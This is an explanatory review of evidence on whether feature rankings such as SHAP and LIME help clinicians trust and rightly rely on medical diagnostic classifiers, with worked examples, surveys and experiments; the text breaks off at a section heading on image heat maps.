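# Do Feature Rankings Help Clinicians Trust Diagnostic Classifiers, and How Do They Mislead?

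## What a feature ranking is and what it means to trust a classifier

A feature ranking lists a predictive model's inputs, or features, in order of how much each contributes to the model's output. In medicine, features can be laboratory values, vital signs, age or regions of an image. The ranking usually appears beside the output of a classifier, a model that assigns a patient to a category such as sepsis or no sepsis, most often with a probability. Many classifiers combine dozens or hundreds of features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model's parameters. Developers add the ranking so that clinicians have more to inspect than the classifier's output.

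*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, for example, describes a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients with sepsis, which is organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection. The model estimated one patient's risk of dying in hospital at 0.84. Of that figure, 0.31 came from the ratio of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in severe illness. A high qSOFA score (a bedside score based on breathing, blood pressure and consciousness) and an elevated lactate of 4.1 mmol/L also increased the estimate. Any intensive-care physician would recognise from these three findings that the patient was very sick.

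Such lists also appear in commercial products. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorized in 2024, takes up to 22 measurements and returns one of four risk categories. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) describes a results screen that also shows the data that weighed most heavily in the score.

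The argument for showing clinicians the list is that they can compare what the model relied on with what they know about medicine. They then have grounds to trust the model if the two agree, and to set the prediction aside if they clash. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, write that rankings let clinicians "verify that model logic aligns with domain knowledge, building trust in the system". Their classifier checks measurements from 11,692 electrocardiograms (ECGs) for a thickened main heart chamber. The top two features of their best model were the duration of the T wave and the deviation of the ST segment in lead V6, both parts of a "strain pattern" that cardiologists already associate with the condition.

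That agreement is weaker support than it looks. No clinician saw the rankings during the study, and Zhou and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They also trained the model on diagnoses that cardiologists made from ECGs, without heart imaging to confirm them. A model that learns to reproduce those diagnoses is likely to rank highly the signs cardiologists look for, whether or not those signs track the actual mass of the heart muscle.

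*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) offers a better case for the claim. It examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. A list of the classifier's most influential words contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The list made it easy to see that the classifier relied on headers, which the accuracy figure did not show. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical data set in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the outcome. That fault would also be obvious if the number appeared in an explanation.

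Both examples are easy to judge because a header word obviously has no bearing on religion, and an identification number has none on disease. Most features in a hospital record, though, have some medical meaning, so a respiratory rate could rank near the top of a list for a good reason or a bad one.

### How the rankings are computed

The simplest ranking comes from the model's weights. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results, so an analyst can sort the features by the size of their weights. Recording age in decades instead of years makes its weight ten times as large without changing any prediction, so analysts first put all features on a common scale. Models made of many decision trees have no such weights. Their software often ranks each feature by adding up how much it helped to separate sick from healthy patients wherever a tree split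 on it. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied both techniques to 1,189 heart-disease records. The logistic regression and the random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) both ranked the slope of the ST segment and chest pain highly, but their overall rankings differed.

Permutation importance works for any model. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the patients so that each patient carries someone else's lactate, and measures the error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio:

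$$\text{importance of a feature}=\frac{\text{expected error with the feature shuffled}}{\text{expected error with the feature intact}}$$

A value of 2 means that the error doubles when the feature becomes uninformative, and a value of 1 means that the model does equally well without it. The number belongs to one particular model. Fisher and colleagues stress that several models can fit the same data almost equally well while leaning on different features, so a feature that is vital to one good model may be idle in another. Zhou and colleagues ran into something similar. They fed measurements from three ECG-reading programs into the same type of classifier and got nearly identical accuracy, yet each version had a different feature in first place. (The three programs supply different measurements, so this is not a pure instance of Fisher's point.)

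LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one prediction at a time. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to the copies that lie closest to the real patient. It then fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers and reports the coefficients as the ranking. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

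$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to patient $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted mismatch between $f$ and $g$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features in the list. The result is an approximation that should hold near this patient and may fail elsewhere. It also depends on choices that the clinician never sees, such as how widely the software samples and how it alters the record.

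SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the average prediction and this patient's prediction. Write $v(S)$ for the risk that the model would give on average if it knew only the features in the set $S$, and $F$ for the set of all features. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

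$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in risk from adding feature $i$ to the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orderings.

Take a sepsis model with two features. The baseline risk, with nothing known about the patient, is 10%. It is 25% with only the lactate known, 15% with only the blood pressure known and 40% with both. Two features can arrive in two orders:

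| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 25 − 10 = 15 points | 40 − 25 = 15 points |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 40 − 15 = 25 points | 15 − 10 = 5 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 20 points | 10 points |

Lactate ranks first with 20 points and blood pressure second with 10, and together they account for the full rise from 10% to 40%. Lactate alone would add 15 points and blood pressure alone would add 5. The remaining 10 points arise only because the patient has both abnormalities at once. SHAP splits this joint effect evenly between the two features, so a clinician who sees "lactate +20, blood pressure +10" cannot tell that it exists.

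Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division in which the shares sum to the prediction, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's share does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. SHAP owes much of its authority to this proof. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, points out that the result is unique only once the function $v$ is fixed. A classifier usually cannot run with blanks, so the software fills in the unknown features from other patients' data. It can draw on all patients or only on those who resemble this one, and the two choices can produce different rankings when features are correlated. With 22 features there are also about 4.2 million subsets to evaluate, so general-purpose SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of them.

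The choice of method can change what a clinician sees for the same patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues explained one random forest's prediction for "Patient 22" in two ways. In the SHAP chart, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of heart disease most, by 0.15. In the LIME-style chart, its contribution was only −0.02, and the absence of angina during exercise lowered the risk most, at −0.13. In both charts, the slope of the ST segment raised the risk. Neither chart contains an arithmetical mistake. They differ because the two methods measure somewhat different things about the model. A cardiologist who saw only one chart could not know that the other method ranked the features differently.

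### Rankings for one patient and for many

A local ranking describes one patient's prediction, and a global ranking describes the model over a whole population. Permutation importance is global, and LIME is local. SHAP values are local, but analysts commonly turn them into a global ranking by averaging their absolute values over all patients. If they kept the signs, a feature that adds 20 points for half the patients and subtracts 20 for the other half would average to zero.

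The two kinds of list can disagree, as Ribeiro and colleagues warned. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, the global top three were the C-reactive protein to albumin ratio, the qSOFA score and the ratio of procalcitonin to white cells. Lactate is not among them, though it raised the risk of the patient described above. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that a feature with a low average can be decisive for a small subgroup. A global list may therefore help a hospital committee decide whether to buy a system, but a doctor at the bedside can learn little from it about why a particular patient scored high. Published studies mostly report global lists. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of sepsis models for intensive care, found that 64 studies used explanation methods, most often SHAP, and usually presented the results as a global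 ranking.

### Trust, reliance and weight of advice

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The distinction between trust and reliance matters more for judging the evidence. Trust is a clinician's stated willingness to rely on a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the clinician's decisions actually follow the system's advice. Clinicians can report high trust and then ignore the advice, or report doubts and follow it anyway when the ward is busy.

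Experimenters often measure reliance by asking for an estimate before and after the advice appears. The weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a physician puts the chance of sepsis at 20%, sees the classifier's estimate of 60%, and settles on 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, meaning the physician moved halfway toward the classifier's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the physician fully adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the physician's initial estimate and erratic when the two are close. For example, a physician who goes from 58% to 64% after advice of 60% scores 3.

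Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was correct. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and overreliance means following advice that is wrong. If a classifier is right about 80 patients in 100, one doctor might follow it for exactly those 80, while another follows it for 80 patients picked at random. On average, the second doctor accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones, yet both doctors have the same average reliance. Researchers can tell them apart only by including cases with known answers, some of them with wrong advice.

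If a feature ranking makes doctors follow all of a classifier's advice more readily, whether right or wrong, their accuracy may still rise simply because the classifier is more accurate than they are. That would be a benefit, but it would not show that the ranking had helped anyone check the model. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that clinicians place unwarranted confidence in models that come with explanations, and become worse at catching large errors. They also argue that trust can rest instead on a system's reliability, safety and fairness. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, for example, without fully understanding how it works.

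### Faithful rankings and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what experts expect. A clinician reading a feature ranking can judge only its plausibility, because testing faithfulness requires running the model on altered inputs and comparing the results. But the argument for rankings depends on both. If a ranking is unfaithful, its agreement with medical knowledge is not evidence about the model. Abgrall and colleagues note that methods that explain a model from outside may use different features from the ones the model uses.

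When a feature ranking accurately describes a bad model, the ranking may look wrong, as it would with the patient identification number, and a clinician can then catch the problem. A bad model is more dangerous when its ranking looks plausible, either because the ranking method misdescribed the model or because the model uses a medically plausible feature in an invalid way. The opposite error is also possible, since a sound model may rank an unfamiliar feature highly because medicine has overlooked it, and a sceptical clinician would then reject good advice.

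This leaves much room for interpretation, as Zhou and colleagues' paper shows. They call the match between their rankings and established cardiology reassuring. When one version of the model ranked the T wave in lead aVR first, they took the ranking as a sign of the potential value of that lead, which they say doctors often overlook. Either reading may be correct, but comparing rankings with established cardiology is a weak test of a model if both familiar and surprising results count in its favor. Padmanabhan and colleagues are more careful about their own heart-disease example. They say that although its patterns also fit cardiology, this fit does not amount to clinical validity.

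Even a perfectly faithful ranking describes the model, not the causes of disease. In *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that their sepsis classifiers often emphasised magnesium, age and variation in red-cell size. They could not rule out that some measurements were taken after the sepsis admission, and they warn that their findings do not show what causes sepsis. *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance*, a study of clots in the brain's veins, includes the same warning about causation in the caption of its SHAP figure.

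Clinicians can easily mistake influential predictors for causes. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites a model for intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections in which sedative use was among the most influential predictors. Doctors give sedatives to many patients on ventilators, so sedative use may simply indicate that a patient was already gravely ill. A clinician who took it for a cause might withhold sedation and harm the patient.

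### Which evidence bears on which part of the claim

Surveys and interviews can establish whether clinicians understand a ranking, want one and say it increases their trust. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed the Sepsis ImmunoScore's screen to 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians, with and without SHAP values. The participants read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the version that had them. One limitation is that the lead author works for the manufacturer. A larger one is that the study's main outcomes did not include decisions, and clinicians can read a bar chart correctly and like it without making better decisions.

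Measuring how a ranking affects clinicians' decisions requires experiments. These are usually vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written cases instead of live patients. To isolate the ranking's effect, a study has to compare the classifier's advice alone with the same advice plus a ranking. Comparing a ranking with no advice would mix the effect of the ranking with the effect of the prediction. If all the advice is correct, the experiment can show that clinicians rely on it more, but not that their judgement is better. Hospital studies involve real patients and time pressure, but they are less controlled because a hospital that installs a system often changes its training, staffing and alarms in the same months. The sepsis review found few studies that connected explanations with clinicians' behaviour or with use in live workflows.

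Studies of clinicians cannot establish whether a feature ranking is itself trustworthy. A mathematical proof can show that a given method will put a misleading feature at the top under stated conditions. Case reports can show that this has happened in real medical models, but not how often. To measure a rate, researchers have to deliberately build a fault into a model and count how often the ranking reveals it.

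## Surveys and interviews on what clinicians think of feature rankings

Clinicians mostly like seeing a feature ranking beside a prediction. The most favourable result comes from a study of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in which Watson and colleagues tested 15 nurses and 15 "providers" (doctors and others who diagnose and prescribe). Each clinician completed eight assessments based on real, de-identified cases. They read the SHAP values correctly 98% of the time, and in all 240 assessments they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result.

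Near-perfect scores like these are hard to learn from. Watson and colleagues give a confidence interval of 95% to 99% for the share of correct readings, which is what 240 independent answers would produce. But the answers came from 30 people who each gave eight, so one confused participant could account for all five errors. Everyone said yes to the question on understanding, which is even less informative because a unanimous answer cannot distinguish a good display from a mediocre one.

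The task was also easy. To interpret a SHAP value, a clinician only has to read from the chart which way a measurement moved the score and how strongly compared with the others. A nurse could read the chart of a badly flawed model just as accurately, since "lactate raised the score most" means the same thing whether or not the model has learned anything true about sepsis.

Like Watson, three co-authors have ties to the manufacturer, Prenosis. The later paper on the test's accuracy lists them as employees. In that paper, Watson and colleagues describe the clinical interpretability of the SHAP values as "separately validated". These ties are a reason to want an outside team to set the questions, but not to doubt the counts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) letter authorizing the test lists overreliance on the device and incorrect interpretation of its results together as one risk to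 health, and names human-factors assessment and labeling as the safeguards. The 30 clinicians' answers bear only on interpretation, not overreliance.

### Small panels in modelling papers

Many of the other favourable figures come from papers that present a new model and add a short clinician survey. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) from wearable ECG monitors. It computes SHAP values for 40 features of the signal, and a large language model turns them into a written report. Eleven of 12 practising cardiologists agreed that the report increases trust.

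Even if those 12 were a random sample of cardiologists, 11 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The cardiologists were also judging written explanations. A fluent paragraph might persuade a doctor who would ignore a bar chart, and it might contain a mistake that the chart does not. The system also warns users when someone appears to have tampered with the ECG signal, so the explanation may not be the only reason a cardiologist trusts it.

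*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports on an even smaller panel. Five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations of a model that predicts whether diabetes will recede after weight-loss surgery. Average scores on the seven items ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The highest score (standard deviation 0.55, or three 5s and two 4s) was for how well the leading features, such as regained weight and long-term blood sugar, fit clinical experience. This item measured how plausible the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were to the model. The paper describes the ratings as hypothesis-generating and warns against reading them as evidence of clinical benefit.

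*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations. Most of the others compared the explanations with published literature, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

A small survey by Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022) had mixed results. Their paper, *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, describes a tool they built to estimate the risk of low quality of life in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. The team invited all 28 professionals at a Dublin clinic to comment on the tool, and eight replied. All eight said they preferred predictions with an explanation, and seven said they would not use a system that gave none. None of the eight had ever used a decision-support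 system.

Although the respondents wanted an explanation, their replies also showed some uncertainty about how to read the SHAP chart and whether to trust the prediction. The model used only three features (the patient's age when the disease began, the caregiver's employment before taking on that role, and a score for breathlessness when lying flat), so the length of the list cannot have been the problem. The original chart placed pink and blue segments along a single line to show what raised and lowered the risk. Antoniadi and colleagues replaced it with a bar chart and a written description, partly because one respondent had asked for a short narrative.

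### Preferences and intended actions

A larger survey lets us compare what physicians like with what they say they would do. In *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) showed physicians an imaginary tool for estimating the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The tool gave a risk estimate, which the researchers presented in different ways, and a recommendation to discharge or refer the patient. The physicians then said what they would do. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an article on the diagnosis of rare diseases, points out that the survey used this intended action as a proxy for trust.

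Of the 170 physicians who took part, 88% preferred explainable outputs. Those who understood an output better also tended to trust it more and to feel more able to explain it to a patient. But the method of explanation did not affect what physicians intended to do.

The links between understanding, explaining and trusting therefore need careful interpretation. A physician who is comfortable with statistics might score highly on all three whatever the display looks like. The intended action did not vary with the method of explanation, as it should have if better explanations increased trust and trust changed decisions. Physicians may have responded more to the tool's recommended action than to the reasons for it, or the explanations may have been too similar to have different effects. The survey does not show which, and what physicians say they intend on a questionnaire may differ from what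 they decide for a patient.

The 88% figure has another weakness. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a report on two citizens' juries, notes that Diprose and colleagues did not ask physicians to choose between explainability and accuracy. The jurors, who did consider that choice, reached very different conclusions. The report suggests that the missing choice may partly explain the difference, but adds that physicians are accountable for their decisions and may want reasons they can give patients. In the Dublin survey, one of the eight respondents said they might use a system without explanations if they knew it was right 80% of the time.

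Knowing that clinicians prefer explanations is useful to a company that wants hospitals to adopt its software, but it is weaker evidence of how explanations affect medical decisions. In one experiment, clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match its influence on their decisions.

### Features that the reader cannot judge

People who argue for rankings assume that clinicians know enough about the listed features to notice when something is wrong. Between 2022 and 2024, a European team asked 13 clinicians at hospitals in Austria, Italy and Germany about this assumption. The team was developing a system to detect cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can be fatal, in people with lung cancer before symptoms appear. The system analyses PET/CT scans, which combine an image of the body's structure with a map of its sugar uptake.

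The interviewers showed each clinician a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient and asked whether they could use it to notice anomalies or malfunctions in the system. This question is much closer to the purpose of a ranking than asking whether the chart is clear. Only a minority said they could use the features in a meaningful way, and all of them were specialists in nuclear medicine, whose work involves interpreting scans of this kind. Three of the clinicians interviewed were such specialists. The clinicians who deal directly with the patients could not use the explanation.

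Seven of the 13 clinicians still called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have, while two gave answers that did not address the question. Several had at first misunderstood what an explanation would be, including one who expected advice on which nutrients to replace. Another clinician wanted to use one to check whether they had typed in the wrong weight for a patient. A feature ranking could well help with that, because the clinician would only need to recognise the feature and know its correct value. Judging whether the model gives the patient's weight the right influence is much harder.

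The features themselves probably explain much of the contrast with the sepsis test. The ImmunoScore's developers deliberately restricted its inputs to objective measurements of the patient's biology, including blood pressure, temperature, creatinine and platelet count, which hospital staff see every day. A nurse who has never heard of SHAP can still understand that a low platelet count raised the score. Oncologists have no such familiarity with features extracted from a PET/CT scan, so the sepsis test's 98% success rate is a poor guide to how clinicians would manage with an imaging model.

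Both findings have limits. The cachexia clinicians were judging their own abilities, and the nuclear medicine specialists might still have missed a real malfunction. The chart also described a fictional patient, in a system still under development. But if most of the intended users say they cannot work with the features, we have little reason to expect them to catch errors by reading the list.

Clinicians can also have difficulty with rankings of familiar features. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure from seven clinical measurements. The group widely preferred the SHAP chart to the alternatives because its graphics were intuitive. Some of them did not know what a SHAP value was, but a person can like the graphics without knowing what the length of a bar represents.

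### What clinicians want besides the ranking

Haas and colleagues explained the same prediction for the same patient with a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation, and a rule produced by a method called Anchors. The counterfactual explanation described how the patient's measurements would have to differ for the model to make a different prediction. The rule was a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. Participants found Anchors too superficial, but they valued counterfactuals because these suggested something a doctor might do.

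That appeal carries a risk, because a counterfactual can be mistaken for treatment advice. Suppose a model's warning would disappear if the patient's sodium were 138 instead of 131 mmol/L. This describes how the model responds to a different number. Low sodium may be a sign of advanced heart failure, in which case correcting it would do more to remove the warning than to help the patient's heart. Haas and colleagues warn that anyone using counterfactuals to choose a treatment needs to constrain and interpret them carefully. A ranking can lead to a similar mistake, but a counterfactual makes the mistake easier because it includes a target value.

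The participants also asked for normal ranges and trends, which a ranking usually leaves out. A doctor cannot tell from a line such as "creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, +8 points" whether 1.4 is high for this patient. The kidneys may be failing if yesterday's value was 0.9, but they are recovering if it was 2.5. A model that uses only the current measurement would give the same SHAP value in both cases. Haas and colleagues recommend a layered display, with a quick overview first and more detail for those who want it.

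Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia. The staff valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations. They wanted explanations to be clear and plausible, and to help them decide what to do next. In the Dublin survey, a respondent asked for a label such as mild, moderate or high risk beside the probability.

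Some clinicians may care more about how certain the model is than about feature rankings. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of participants said it was important to know how much each feature contributed, both to the model as a whole and to individual recommendations. The model's uncertainty received the most "strongly agree" answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated an intuitive grasp of the model's mathematics as significantly less important. A SHAP chart does not show the model's uncertainty, and it looks equally precise whether the training data included thousands of similar patients or almost none.

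Preferences also vary among clinicians. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten doctors in Pavia to rate explanations from a system that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs to go into hospital. Each case came with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network, which models how the patient's characteristics and the outcome depend on one another. The doctors favoured SHAP for its simplicity, and mostly rated explanations as more helpful when they found them easier to understand.

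Two doctors, one from emergency medicine and one from infectious diseases, rated each case independently. Bergomi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the two sets of ratings matched. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three methods. So although the doctors preferred SHAP on average, they disagreed a good deal about which explanations were clear or useful. All ten doctors had also watched a training video on how to read the displays, which a busy ward may not be able to offer.

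### Conflicting rankings and wrong predictions

In the Australian interviews, Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when two rankings disagree. They used a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early-warning system. For one patient, they showed the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. One method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while none of the other method's three factors did. For another patient, both methods included the relevant vital sign but ranked it differently.

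The disagreement did not greatly trouble the clinicians, provided that the alert was accurate. That is reasonable when their main task is to reach a deteriorating patient in time, but a ranking is supposed to help a clinician decide whether to believe an alert. These clinicians were willing to overlook a poor ranking because the alert was correct, which they would not yet know at the bedside. Rahman and colleagues chose only cases in which the model was right, partly to see whether clinicians would reject a good prediction because of an imperfect explanation, so the interviews cannot show how the same clinicians would respond to conflicting rankings when the alert was false.

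Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most for establishing initial trust, and matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. This is plausible, since staff who have watched a system perform for a year have better evidence than any single chart, but it remains a prediction. Eleven of the 14 participants had used decision-support tools, none of them driven by AI, and the other three had used no computer-based tools. The researchers interviewed each participant once, for 45 to 60 minutes, and did not follow anyone through months of use. If the prediction is right, rankings influence clinicians most when the clinicians know least about how often the system fails.

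Bergomi and colleagues showed each doctor in Pavia five correct and five incorrect predictions. The doctors knew that some were incorrect, but not which ones. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must also have agreed with 72% of the incorrect ones. Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's advice.

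The figure probably overstates the number of medical mistakes. Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as incorrect if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The doctors in the study also saw the correct predictions first, which could have built their confidence in the system and encouraged them to agree with later predictions. Still, the explanations did not lead them to reject most of the predictions counted as incorrect. Every case came with all three explanations, so we cannot tell whether the doctors would have agreed more or less often if they had seen only the prediction.

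## Experiments on whether rankings change trust and decisions

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested the same AI advice with and without a feature ranking on 86 intensive-care doctors. The doctors were prescribing rather than diagnosing. For each patient with sepsis, they chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Nobody knows the best doses for such patients, so the experiment could measure how much the prescriptions changed but not whether they improved.

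### Sepsis treatment with and without a ranking

The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system that had learned which doses to recommend from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. Each doctor worked through four practice cases and then 12 more, which covered four arms. In the baseline arm, the doctors saw only the patient's data. Another arm added the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, a third added the AI's recommended doses, and a fourth added those recommended doses and a list of the five top-ranked features. Different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for that patient across arms.

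Adding the ranking to the AI's recommendation had no visible influence on what doctors prescribed. Their fluid prescriptions differed from the baseline by an average of 90 ml/h when they saw the recommendation alone, and by 85 ml/h when they also saw the ranking. For the vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both arms. Doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on a case with the ranking and 79 seconds with the recommendation alone, and the times did not differ significantly across the four arms.

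Nagendran and colleagues measured the distance from the baseline dose in either direction, so an increase of 50 ml/h and a decrease of 50 ml/h both counted as 50. These shifts are therefore not weights of advice. Two groups of doctors will rarely prescribe exactly the same average dose, so some shift will appear even if the advice has no effect. The arm with other doctors' doses had a shift of 70 ml/h that was not statistically significant. The shifts of 90 and 85 ml/h therefore probably overstate how much the AI changed doctors' doses. This matters less when comparing the two, because both contain the same kind of noise.

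After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely their prescribed doses matched the AI's explained advice, which considerably weakens the evidence from favourable surveys.

The ranking was weak, which limits what we can conclude about better ones. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups, or "states", and recommends one pair of doses for each. The list ranked features by how close the patient's values were to the group's average, so a patient's potassium could come first just because it was typical of the group. The ranking helps explain why the software put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should receive a particular dose. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

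Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, retrained the same kind of model on newer records and explained it with SHAP. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four patients each while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a recommendation and a SHAP chart of the five most influential variables, and one with a recommendation and a bar chart comparing five possible treatments. For both fluids and the vasopressor, the clinicians chose whether to start or increase, stop or reduce, or make no change, rather than setting exact doses.

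The SHAP chart improved the clinicians' opinion of the AI. With the chart, they rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale than with the written recommendation alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But in all three AI conditions, they chose the exact treatment the AI recommended about 42% of the time. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation matched it 33% of the time.

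With 24 decisions in each condition, 42% is ten decisions and 33% is eight. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to test differences in agreement, so the lack of change is much weaker evidence than the dose comparison by Nagendran and colleagues. Part of the increase in the ratings could also have come from clinicians getting used to the system, because they all saw the written recommendation before the SHAP chart.

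The recordings show that counting only full agreement understates the AI's influence. Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision, but 12 "negotiated" with it. They might accept the fluids and reject the vasopressor, change the dose, or wait to see how the patient responded to one treatment before starting the other. Three others either followed the whole recommendation or made their own decision each time, and two always accepted at least part of it. Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done, which may have encouraged this selective use.

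For some clinicians, the ranking made the advice harder to accept. One could not see why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function and hydration, was a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors, and went against the AI's advice. Another had expected to see central venous pressure on the chart and spent extra effort guessing the basis for the recommendation. Like the list in the larger experiment, this SHAP chart explained why the model had placed the patient in a group, but the clinicians wanted to know why that group needed the treatment.

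### Survival estimates with a random ranking

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) measured weight of advice directly. They gave 32 physicians in Vienna the paper records of 59 critically ill patients and asked them to estimate each patient's chance of survival in intensive care. The physicians then saw an AI's estimate, gave a second estimate and decided whether to admit the patient or provide palliative care. They had four hours for all 59 patients and spent about three minutes on each.

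The researchers told the physicians that two independent AI systems would advise them, one of which explained its estimates. In fact, both displays showed the same survival probabilities, taken from a published risk score for COVID-19. The only difference was that one display included a chart of influential factors. Software randomly chose which display each physician saw for each patient.

The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Laxar and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase the weight and chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.2. Their result makes an increase that large unlikely in this setting, though a small one remains possible. The overall median was 0.33, but physicians did not change their estimate at all in 30% of cases, and the median weight in the rest was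 0.5.

Trust followed a different pattern. In February 2023, eight to 14 months after the sessions, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Among those who remembered, the median was 7 out of 10 for the system with explanations and 4 for the one without. At the end of each session, physicians had given the software in general a median trust score of 4. The later gap may reflect a belief that a system with explanations deserves more trust as much as it reflects any trust the physicians felt while using it.

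Laxar and colleagues also made up part of the explanation, mixing real influences with invented ones and generating all the values in the chart at random. Physicians therefore remembered placing more trust in a system whose explanation gave no reliable information about how it had reached its estimate. This supports the worry that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust.

The random values make the experiment a poor test of whether an accurate ranking would change decisions. Some physicians questioned the factors on the chart, and Laxar and colleagues suggest that this made them more sceptical of the advice. They also suggest that the time limit gave physicians too little time to examine the chart. An accurate ranking of familiar features might have had more influence, but physicians might also have been too busy to use it.

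### Heat maps and other explanations for images

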